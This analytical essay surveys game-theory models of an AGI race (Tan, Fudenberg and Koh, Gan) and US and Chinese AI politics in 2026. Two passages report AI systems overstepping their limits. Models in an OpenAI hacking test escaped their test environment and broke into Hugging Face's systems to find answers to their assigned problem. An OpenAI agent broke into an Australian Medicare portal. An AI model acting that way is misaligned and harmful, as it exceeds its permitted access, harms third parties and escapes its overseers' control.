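Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops the case in which the rival is about to deploy. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Let V be the value of the prize, a the probability that the system is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and m the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. The two payoffs are:

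First to deploy: (1 − m)aV − (1 − a)D − I

Second: maV − (1 − a)D

Each developer tries to move just before the other, so the race ends as soon as going first is worth as much as coming second. The expected loss, (1 − a)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels when they are set equal. Developers therefore deploy once the prize reaches I/((1 − 2m)a), however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

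Deployment is worth more than zero to the first developer only if the prize exceeds a higher threshold, (I + (1 − a)D)/((1 − m)a). It benefits the two developers together only if the prize covers both their losses. The table uses the earlier example with a deployment cost of 8 and the whole prize going to the winner.

| Loss from a disaster (D) | Prize at which a race ends in deployment | Prize at which the first developer breaks even | Prize at which the two together break even |
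|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 400 | 10 | 110 | 210 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 260 | 510 |

When D is 1,000, a developer racing for a prize of 100 deploys even though it expects to lose 128. Tan calls the range of prizes between the first two thresholds, here 10 to 260, the "suicide region". It widens as D grows because the break-even prize rises. A bigger disaster therefore means that developers expect to lose on more of their deployments, though it doesn't make them deploy any sooner.

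The cancellation is exact only if both systems are equally dangerous. If a developer puts the risk at 20 per cent for its own system and 30 per cent for its rival's, going first is better by 80 + 0.1D before costs, so it has more reason to deploy when the potential disaster is larger. Tan calls the extra term a saviour premium, and cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as executives who have justified competing in roughly these terms. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them must be wrong. By contrast, a developer that put its rival's risk at only 10 per cent would gain 80 − 0.1D by going first, and would rather let the rival win if D were above 800.

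Tan concludes that voluntary pauses will fail unless something changes the payoffs. One option is to guarantee the second developer part of the prize. When D is 1,000, guaranteeing 49 per cent would raise the prize needed to trigger deployment from 10 to 510, the level at which the two developers together break even. Another is to penalise unsafe deployment, but the penalty would have to equal 2D to have the same effect. Tan accepts that no company or government could put up that much money in advance, and expects smaller penalties to help only partly.

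Cooperation could also increase the expected damage. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's model to any number of competitors and points out that developers who pool their work may finish sooner, which would leave less time for safety research.

### When danger restrains both sides

Tan contrasts his argument with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive if its rival fears retaliation, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. Two AI developers would be in the same position if each expected the other to wait. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in a RAND Corporation model that Tan summarises, study players who choose whether to cooperate before a race begins. Racing is each player's best choice when the first-mover advantage is large. Mutual restraint becomes stable when the expected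 harm from misaligned AGI (AGI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) is greater than that advantage. In the example above, this happens once D passes 400.

Mutual restraint can be stable without being certain, because each player will still race if it expects the other to. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such things are easy to say on a stage, but both men were describing a similar coordination problem.

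In a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can respond to each other over time. Each firm chooses a speed between zero and some maximum, and can change it at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady fraction g of the maximum speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α when it moves at full speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival does.

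If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year, but they run an avoidable yearly risk of disaster, or hazard. Racing together is better for both only if the hazard is below that figure. A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α a year, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. A firm will therefore keep racing against a rival that never slows unless the hazard is above (1 − g)α.

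To take illustrative rates, let α be 40 per cent, β 30 per cent and g one half. The two cutoffs are then 5 and 20 per cent a year. If the hazard is below 5 per cent, racing is stable and permanent pacing, in which both firms hold back so that safety research can keep up, is not. Between 5 and 20 per cent, either racing or pacing can last. Above 20 per cent, pacing is stable and a firm that always races could do better by slowing down. (When the hazard grows with a firm's lead over safety research, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with a single equivalent figure that they call the effective hazard.)

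In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. In one of the paper's numerical examples, two firms that start level would each get 0.40 per unit of current profit by pacing together and 0.345 by racing. A firm slightly ahead that slows while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so it does better to race unless it expects the rival to stop racing once the two are level.

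Firms may keep racing even when the hazard is very high. The systems they have already built stay dangerous during a pause, and if safety research is far behind, it may take years to catch up. A firm in that position would rather keep racing and collect its profits while it can. A race that has gone on too long is therefore harder to stop, even when everyone recognises the danger.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that matches its speed gives up less of its own. If g rose from one half to three quarters in the illustration, the cutoffs would fall from 5 and 20 per cent to 2.5 and 10 per cent. Patience also helps if the hazard rises as the race goes on, because a patient firm puts more weight on the dangerous later years.

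Setbacks were private in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, but their game still has the same three ranges if each player must either always play safe or always play unsafe. The cutoffs between the ranges are maximum risks of about 52 and 92 per cent.

### Why the predictions differ

Tan compares deploying first with letting a rival deploy, so his calculation leaves out the outcome in which neither does. Fudenberg and Koh let a firm consider whether its rival would slow down in response. Tan recognizes that this matters, writing that if monitoring showed a rival was far from being able to deploy, the leading developer could go back to weighing the prize against the full loss from a disaster.

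As evidence for his model, Tan notes that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as experts were warning about extinction. But we would see the same acceleration if leaders did not believe the warnings, or if both sides were stuck in a race when both could have slowed down. It's also unclear that each country must treat the other's deployment as inevitable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

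Tan's result also depends on one deployment replacing another, which leaves the total risk unchanged. If, instead, both systems can be in use and either could cause the disaster, a developer that joins a rival certain to deploy raises the total risk from 20 to 36 per cent. Deploying first then has an expected payoff of 0.64 × 100 − 0.36D, compared with −0.2D for waiting, so it is better only if D is below 400. The limit is the same when the rival would wait, because the developer's choice matters only if the rival's system doesn't cause the disaster, and in that case the developer faces the original gamble.

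Today's developers run their systems side by side, and each new system can add to the danger. The cancellation argument is therefore a poor guide to ordinary releases, even if no developer can stop its rivals. Its assumption that one system replaces another may be right for a first AGI so powerful that its owner could stop everyone else.

Restraint also depends on whether firms can respond to each other later. In Tan's model, deployment ends the game, so nobody can reward restraint or punish a lack of it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can resume racing at any time, and each may keep to a safe pace because it knows that if it races, the other will too. This threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing.

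*Racing to Ruin* suggests that being able to see a pause matters more than being able to reverse it. Firms in this model can't restart once they stop, but if each immediately sees when the other stops, they never race beyond a certain point. A firm that stops there knows its rival, left racing alone, will stop too, because the extra profit from a longer lead is no longer worth the danger. Competition still takes them further than a single firm would go. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm whose rival never started would stop at a capability of about 1.9, where the hazard is 0.43, while two competitors could go as far as 3.5, where it is 0.8.

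If a rival is slow to detect that a firm has stopped, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. When detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Even two rational firms will race until disaster if each thinks its rival is likely enough to be a fanatic who will never stop.

The models also differ on what a smaller AI accident would do. Tan expects such a "warning shot" to have little effect unless it leads governments to impose penalties or prize-sharing, and thinks it could even speed up a race between developers who each trust only themselves. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, an accident that convinced firms the hazard was higher could make pacing possible where it wasn't before. If developers slowed down after an accident without any new law, that would be evidence against Tan's account. Continued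 racing would be weaker evidence for it, because firms in the middle range may fail to coordinate.

### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much a month's delay would have to improve safety before an AI company, or lab, accepted it. His model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of new AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab ends up with a valuable business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning that prize.

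Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period, which is close to the probability of a catastrophe when risks are small. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay by every lab would cut cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + k(N − 1)p

Gan's main case has 3 labs (N) and a monthly discount rate (r) of 0.25 per cent. The contest sensitivity (k), which is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, is 0.075. The prize's share of everything the labs could gain (p) is 0.5.

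A lab that finishes a month early collects its money sooner, which is worth 0.25 per cent of what it expects to receive. It also has a better chance of winning the prize. A month's lead multiplies its odds against each rival by about 1.08, and a year's lead by about 2.5. For three labs that are otherwise level, the better chance from a month's lead is worth 0.075 × 0.5 × 2/3, or another 2.5 per cent, which brings the total gain to 2.75 per cent.

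The lab weighs this gain against the danger that its own speed adds. Each lab contributes a third of the hazard in this model, so one lab's delay removes only a third of what a delay by all three would remove. The lab therefore delays only if the benefit of a delay by all three is at least three times its own gain, or 8.25 per cent.

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Per cent a month |
|---|---|---|
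| Getting the money sooner | r | 0.25 |
| Ignoring the hazard from its own speed that falls on other labs | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Competing for the prize | k(N − 1)p | 7.50 |
| Total | Nr + k(N − 1)p | 8.25 |

If a common rule slows every lab equally, no lab's odds of winning change, and the labs together take the whole hazard into account. Their only remaining reason to hurry is the discount rate, so they would accept a month's delay if it cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 per cent. A racing lab deciding alone would require a cut 33 times as large, or 8.25 per cent. A month's delay that cuts the hazard by between 0.25 and 8.25 per cent would therefore benefit the labs as a group, but no lab would choose it alone.

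These figures rest on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how hard labs race, so they are not evidence of either. Gan took an 18-month takeoff and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then set k so that labs in the model would choose that share. The hurdle of 8.25 per cent follows from that assumption.

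| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research (per cent) | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing (assumed) | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Three labs, with no advantage from finishing first | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

A rule that leaves 0.06 per cent of computing power for capability research is close to a ban. The labs would agree to it partly because Gan's model leaves out the money they earn from customers in the meantime, and because waiting costs them only 3 per cent a year. The rule also maximizes the labs' gains without counting the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

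With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The common rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 per cent. Gan's claim that competition for the prize causes most of the excess risk is less secure. The competition and the labs' disregard for harm to others multiply each other, so the share attributed to each depends on which he removes first. In the 75 per cent scenario, competition accounts for 91 per cent of the excess if he removes it first, but only 39 per cent if he first makes labs count all the hazard from their own research. In the 25 per cent scenario, the figures are 69 and 20 per cent.

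Delay is valuable here only because safety research continues in the meantime. Without that research, slower development would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan's assumptions become inconsistent if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of k then leads racing labs to spend half their computing power on research.

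Restraint by one lab lowers the chance of catastrophe substantially, but only by about a quarter as much as the common rule would if it bound all three. If one lab slows to the pace of the rule, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent.

More safety work can also lead labs to race faster. Gan finds that if every lab must raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent, but it would be 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed. He therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

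### More rivals

If the prize is worth three times the business each lab ends up with anyway, Gan's hurdle is 5 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 per cent for three and 10.6 per cent for four. It rises because each new lab is another competitor to take the prize from, and because each lab counts a smaller share of the total danger. The share of computing power spent on capability research also rises, from 11 per cent with two labs to 50 per cent with three and 95 per cent with four, the most the model allows.

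That calculation holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given research share, however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds as much hazard as the others, the incentive to compete for the prize peaks at three labs and then weakens. Individual labs may slow down as more join, but the overall chance of catastrophe still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. The paper's model divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, whereas each of Gan's labs brings its own. The paper finds that splitting the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk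 of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

Tan expects the same result with many competitors as with two, because the shared loss cancels between any two of them. The number of rivals might still matter by changing the probability q in the opening example. If each of four rivals had a 20 per cent chance of deploying, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would deploy would be 59 per cent. A developer that would have trusted any one of them to wait could reasonably expect someone to deploy.

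A merger would reduce the number of rivals but also concentrate control over a very powerful technology, and none of these calculations includes that drawback.

### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so their rivals may not know how far ahead they are. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a version in which each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly abandons a safe pace can build a lead during the lag, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

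The table applies the paper's formula to the earlier illustrative rates, assuming a discount rate of 15 per cent a year and a hazard that stays constant once firms are ahead of safety research.

| Yearly hazard (per cent) | Longest lag at which both firms can keep to a safe pace |
|---|---|
| 3 | None, even if progress is visible at once |
| 6 | 8 months |
| 10 | 3 years and 4 months |
| 25 | Any length |

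Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. In this version, racing also remains a possible outcome at every lag and hazard, though Fudenberg and Koh use a looser definition of equilibrium here that allows threats a firm might not carry out. They suggest that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their internal models, since faster detection would make cheating less tempting.

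More openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* finds that when trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can give each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. The outcome in which both stop early can then disappear until detection is fast enough. Tan worries that late in a race, a developer that sees its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. He would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

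Publishing research findings has a different effect from revealing how advanced a model is. Gan argues that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would face the full danger of its own research because that research would advance everyone's systems. The labs would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set. But a lab that published late or kept some work private would regain an advantage. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which his model leaves out.

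### Whether a state can win by racing

Arguments for a race between states usually rest on how much the winner would gain. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a government that wants to survive can't let an adversary get it first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premise that superintelligence would give this advantage, but argue that the premise makes racing self-defeating.

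A technology that could defeat any army would threaten the survival of every other state, including those with nuclear weapons, so they would have good reason to sabotage or attack the project before it was finished. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but such a large project would be hard to hide, and spies might steal the results and erase the builder's lead. If the project succeeded, a system able to overpower foreign armies could also overpower the state that built it. Racing makes losing control more likely because it leaves less time to learn how to control the system. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a handful of people decisive power over their fellow citizens, so an American project could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

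Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the choice as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, so each state prefers to hold back if the other does. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice unless a state thinks its rival is more than 89 per cent likely to race.

Another of their examples is much less reassuring. Suppose the United States thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will develop it, which it regards as equally disastrous. A government concerned only with survival will go ahead, because 10 per cent is less than 20. The case for restraint therefore depends on the estimates. Better verification could reverse the decision by bringing the second figure below the first,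 and so could a belief that racing would add more than 10 percentage points of risk from war or a coup at home.

Each danger in the argument can be disputed. Rendall and colleagues agree that a race could lead to war but give reasons to doubt that a state would attack to prevent a race. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and striking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research would be reckless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. This weakens both the case for racing and the claim that rivals would have to stop the winner by force.

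If Katzke and Futerman are right, states that race have either misjudged the dangers or failed to trust each other, and reliable verification could change their decisions. Tan's developers, by contrast, understand the dangers and deploy anyway. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That may be too optimistic if private companies build superintelligence. In Gan's account of a frontier lab, customer services, safety research and capability research share the same chips, so an inspector would have to find out what a data centre was computing as well as where it was.

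## Domestic political pressure on governments and AI developers

Most models of an AI race give each country or company a single aim, such as surviving or winning a prize. But decision-makers also have elections to win, investors to satisfy and jobs to keep. Some could gain from a dangerous AI release that left their country worse off.

### Who gains from speed and who pays for an accident

Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, that what matters to a country is how much of AI's benefit remains after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He adds that the benefits and losses may fall on different people. The table applies this idea to the people who decide how fast AI develops. Entries marked "documented" rest on public statements, laws or events, and those marked "inferred" are guesses about what someone in that position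 would want or expect.

| Who decides | Gains from speed | Losses from an accident | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US administration | A lead over China, military use without a supplier's limits (documented); economic growth (inferred) | Votes and reputation (inferred) | Gains count before each election (inferred); the president leaves office in January 2029 (documented) |
| Chinese leadership | Wider use of AI in industry (documented) | Public order and the Communist Party's authority (inferred) | Industrial targets for 2027 and 2030 (documented); leaders expect to face later losses themselves (inferred) |
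| Developers' executives | Revenue and new capital (documented) | Permission to sell a model (documented); their jobs (inferred) | Revenue within weeks of a release, some harms only years later (inferred) |
| Investors | Higher share prices (documented) | No more than they invested (documented) | Prices move within days (documented); some investors expect to sell before an accident (inferred) |

A large enough catastrophe would harm everyone listed in the table. Their interests differ most from the public's when an accident is smaller or comes later.

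Suppose an early release would bring a country gains worth 10 this year but carry a 3 per cent chance of an accident in each of the next ten years, or 30 per cent in all. An accident would cost 100, so the expected loss is 30 and the country should wait. A president who leaves office in two years and ignores any later losses counts only 6 of that 30, and so allows the release. The same president would block it if the whole risk fell within those two years.

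We should therefore expect leaders with short horizons to act sooner against hacking, which can do damage immediately, than against AI that might escape human control years from now. US policy in 2026 fits this prediction, since the main executive order on frontier models dealt with their ability to carry out cyberattacks. But officials had better evidence about hacking than about loss of control, so a far-sighted government might also have acted against hacking first.

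Some of these people are also in losing positions, which can make a gamble attractive. Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026. It may hope that an AI boom will help it recover before 2028, but it could equally abandon an unpopular industry. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. A company losing that much depends on investors' belief in its next model, although this alone doesn't show that its executives take more risks.

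### The case for speed

American politicians and companies most often defend speed by pointing to China. When Trump postponed signing an AI order in May 2026, he told reporters that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (PBS News, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*, 2026). The Week's *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?* describes some Republican candidates who backed the construction of data centres, which house AI companies' chips, because they feared losing an AI war to China.

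The economist Kenneth Rogoff, whose theorem with Bulow cast doubt on reputation as a support for debt, thinks this argument is self-defeating. In a 2026 column, *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments*, he points out that China has repeatedly copied or stolen American advances. If it can keep doing so, a permanent race gives the United States no lasting lead and makes both countries less safe. He concludes that they will eventually need to cooperate, as the nuclear powers did on arms control. He accepts that regulators will make mistakes but thinks governments can correct those more easily than the results of a rushed technology.

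His main example is a test in which OpenAI switched off many safeguards on its models to see how well the models could hack. They escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assigned problem. Nobody noticed for days. The incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of a test, but not that competition with China caused the mistake.

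Copying strengthens Rogoff's case, though he doesn't mention it. If Chinese developers depend on American breakthroughs, slower progress in the United States would slow them too, so restraint would do less harm than its opponents claim. The argument is weaker if a brief lead could be decisive, as it might be for whoever builds AGI first. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that China was about six months behind, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Politicians can still point to a lead that short at the next election, even though it is a poor basis for long-term security.

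Domestic industry can also change a government's position. France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) links the reversal to Mistral, a French start-up that raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its founders, Cédric O, had been the government's digital minister and warned that the Act could kill the company. Trump's election cannot explain the reversal, which happened a year before it. ChatGPT's success might explain it, since it showed every government how valuable AI could be, but not why France in particular turned against a rule it had proposed.

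### The case for restraint

Public opinion in the United States favours slower AI development. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. However, people can hold this view without acting on it, and the poll had no question about what they would give up for slower progress.

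State governments have acted sooner than Congress. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of their revenue. With fines this small, these laws will restrain developers mainly by exposing conduct that staff, customers and prosecutors can act on.

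Employees can put pressure on executives more quickly. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so executives have reason to listen. But many of these researchers own shares in their employers. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed.

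Accidents give outsiders a reason to intervene. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company that hides such an incident avoids trouble for a few months but risks a harsher response later, much like a finance minister who conceals a government's poor finances.

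### The June 2026 order and the export controls

The US government's treatment of frontier AI changed direction three times in six weeks. Officials had prepared an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release, but Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May, hours before it was due to begin.

Trump gave competition with China as his reason for postponing the AI executive order, but there are other explanations. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes people who said that several chief executives could not attend. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes an overnight campaign against the order by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". The three men got Trump's attention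 that night even though much of his own political base favours regulating AI, as Fortune (2026) noted at the time.

Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June. In one important change, developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, instead of up to 90. Both versions made the arrangement voluntary and ruled out a licensing requirement.

If Trump mainly feared that review would make the United States lose its lead, the shorter window would have partly addressed his objection. It would also have satisfied companies that wanted to release models sooner, whatever they thought about China. The sequence of events suggests that lobbying shortened the review and that competition with China was the reason given publicly. The lobbyists did not get everything they wanted, because the plan for a review survived.

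Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration took a much more disruptive step when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was the version for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to selected organisations. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

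Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it had refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws. It said the government already knew about these flaws and other companies' models could also find them.

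Some evidence suggests that hostility towards Anthropic affected the decision. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking ability. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. According to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*, Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the administration on AI, wondered whether the White House was using the law against an opponent.

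OpenAI's case complicates that explanation. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news", and notes that officials approved a broad launch in July. The think tank is critical of Trump, but its account suggests that the administration was willing to delay a release by a company it got on with. The difference may be that OpenAI agreed when asked and Anthropic had refused.

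The administration lifted the controls after less than three weeks, and Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to help develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. These promises mostly concerned later models. But Tech Policy Press reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited "appropriate safeguards" when he first let some partners use Mythos again, so Anthropic may also have made changes that satisfied officials.

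Both sides had a lot to lose from a long dispute. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a company whose models the government could switch off. It went public in November and raised about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The need for capital gave Anthropic a reason to accept government review, though it usually encourages developers to hurry. The administration risked persuading allies to buy elsewhere. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the episode showed the danger of relying too much on certain models.

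The export controls also weaken the idea that fear of China drives American policy. Officials must have known that withdrawing the country's most capable public models would hurt a leading American developer more than a 90-day review would. A new and serious danger could justify that harm. If the danger was as small as Anthropic claimed, politics changed the decision as well as the justification. The government has not published the evidence needed to tell which account is right.

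### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had already sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon ended its agreement with the company and in March 2026 declared it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security.

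Military demand can explain why the Pentagon changed supplier, since a commander may reasonably not want a company to decide which missions its software can support. But the Pentagon could have met that need by cancelling the contract. The designation went further by discouraging other contractors from using Anthropic's models, which gave every developer more to lose by refusing. Anthropic lost business because of its restraint, while its rival OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

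On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. A federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

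The rulings can be reconciled, since a government can have both a lawful reason to avoid a supplier and an unlawful wish to punish it. Together they suggest that Anthropic would probably have lost the contract over security concerns under any administration that wanted unrestricted use, and that politics made the punishment harsher. Hegseth's remarks in June support this reading, though he made them months after the designation.

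Within about four months, the same government had penalised Anthropic for placing too many limits on one set of customers and too few on another. The more obvious lesson for an executive who saw both episodes was to agree with the administration, whether it wanted safeguards removed or added, since neither caution nor speed looked safe.

### China's warnings and its industrial aims

Chinese leaders have begun to describe AI's dangers in language once confined to researchers. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called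 it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

The government also wants AI throughout the economy. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70 per cent penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and 90 per cent by 2030. In the same month as the Qiushi essay, the economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The government has also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but the controls could also protect Chinese companies' advantages.

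Short horizons probably explain less risk-taking in China than in the United States. Xi Jinping has led the party since 2012 and faces no term limit as president, so he has more reason than Trump to worry about an accident ten years from now. He also could not easily blame a disaster on a previous government. But China has no opposition party or free press that could expose a danger early, and local officials who want growth may not report problems to him.

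China's warnings are also harder to interpret because it is behind the United States. A country that is behind may gamble to catch up, but it would also benefit from an international agreement that slowed the leader. Beijing could therefore have selfish reasons to publicise a danger it sincerely believes in. Publishing a warning in a party journal is also easier than holding back a model that Chinese companies want to sell.

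Beijing can impose commercial costs on AI companies when its own authority is at stake. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before launching many public AI services, largely to control political content. If it used the same power to delay a commercially valuable model because of the risk of losing control of it, the delay would show that the new language about that risk had changed a decision. The measures announced so far are compatible with sincere concern, but they leave the industrial targets in place.

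### Do voters punish leaders over AI?

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI was a prominent issue, mainly because of data centres. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the results differed little between Democratic and Republican areas.

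Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. But when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people what had driven their votes, only 1 per cent chose AI. These findings are compatible, because an issue can matter to people without deciding their vote. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby and still voted for Republican candidates.

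Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, PBS News reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). A national swing also favoured them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost even though he had grown more sceptical of data centres before the vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had described a similar shift by the Republican candidates for governor and senator in Ohio, who also lost. That these Republicans changed position is better evidence of political pressure than that they lost, because it shows what they expected voters to punish.

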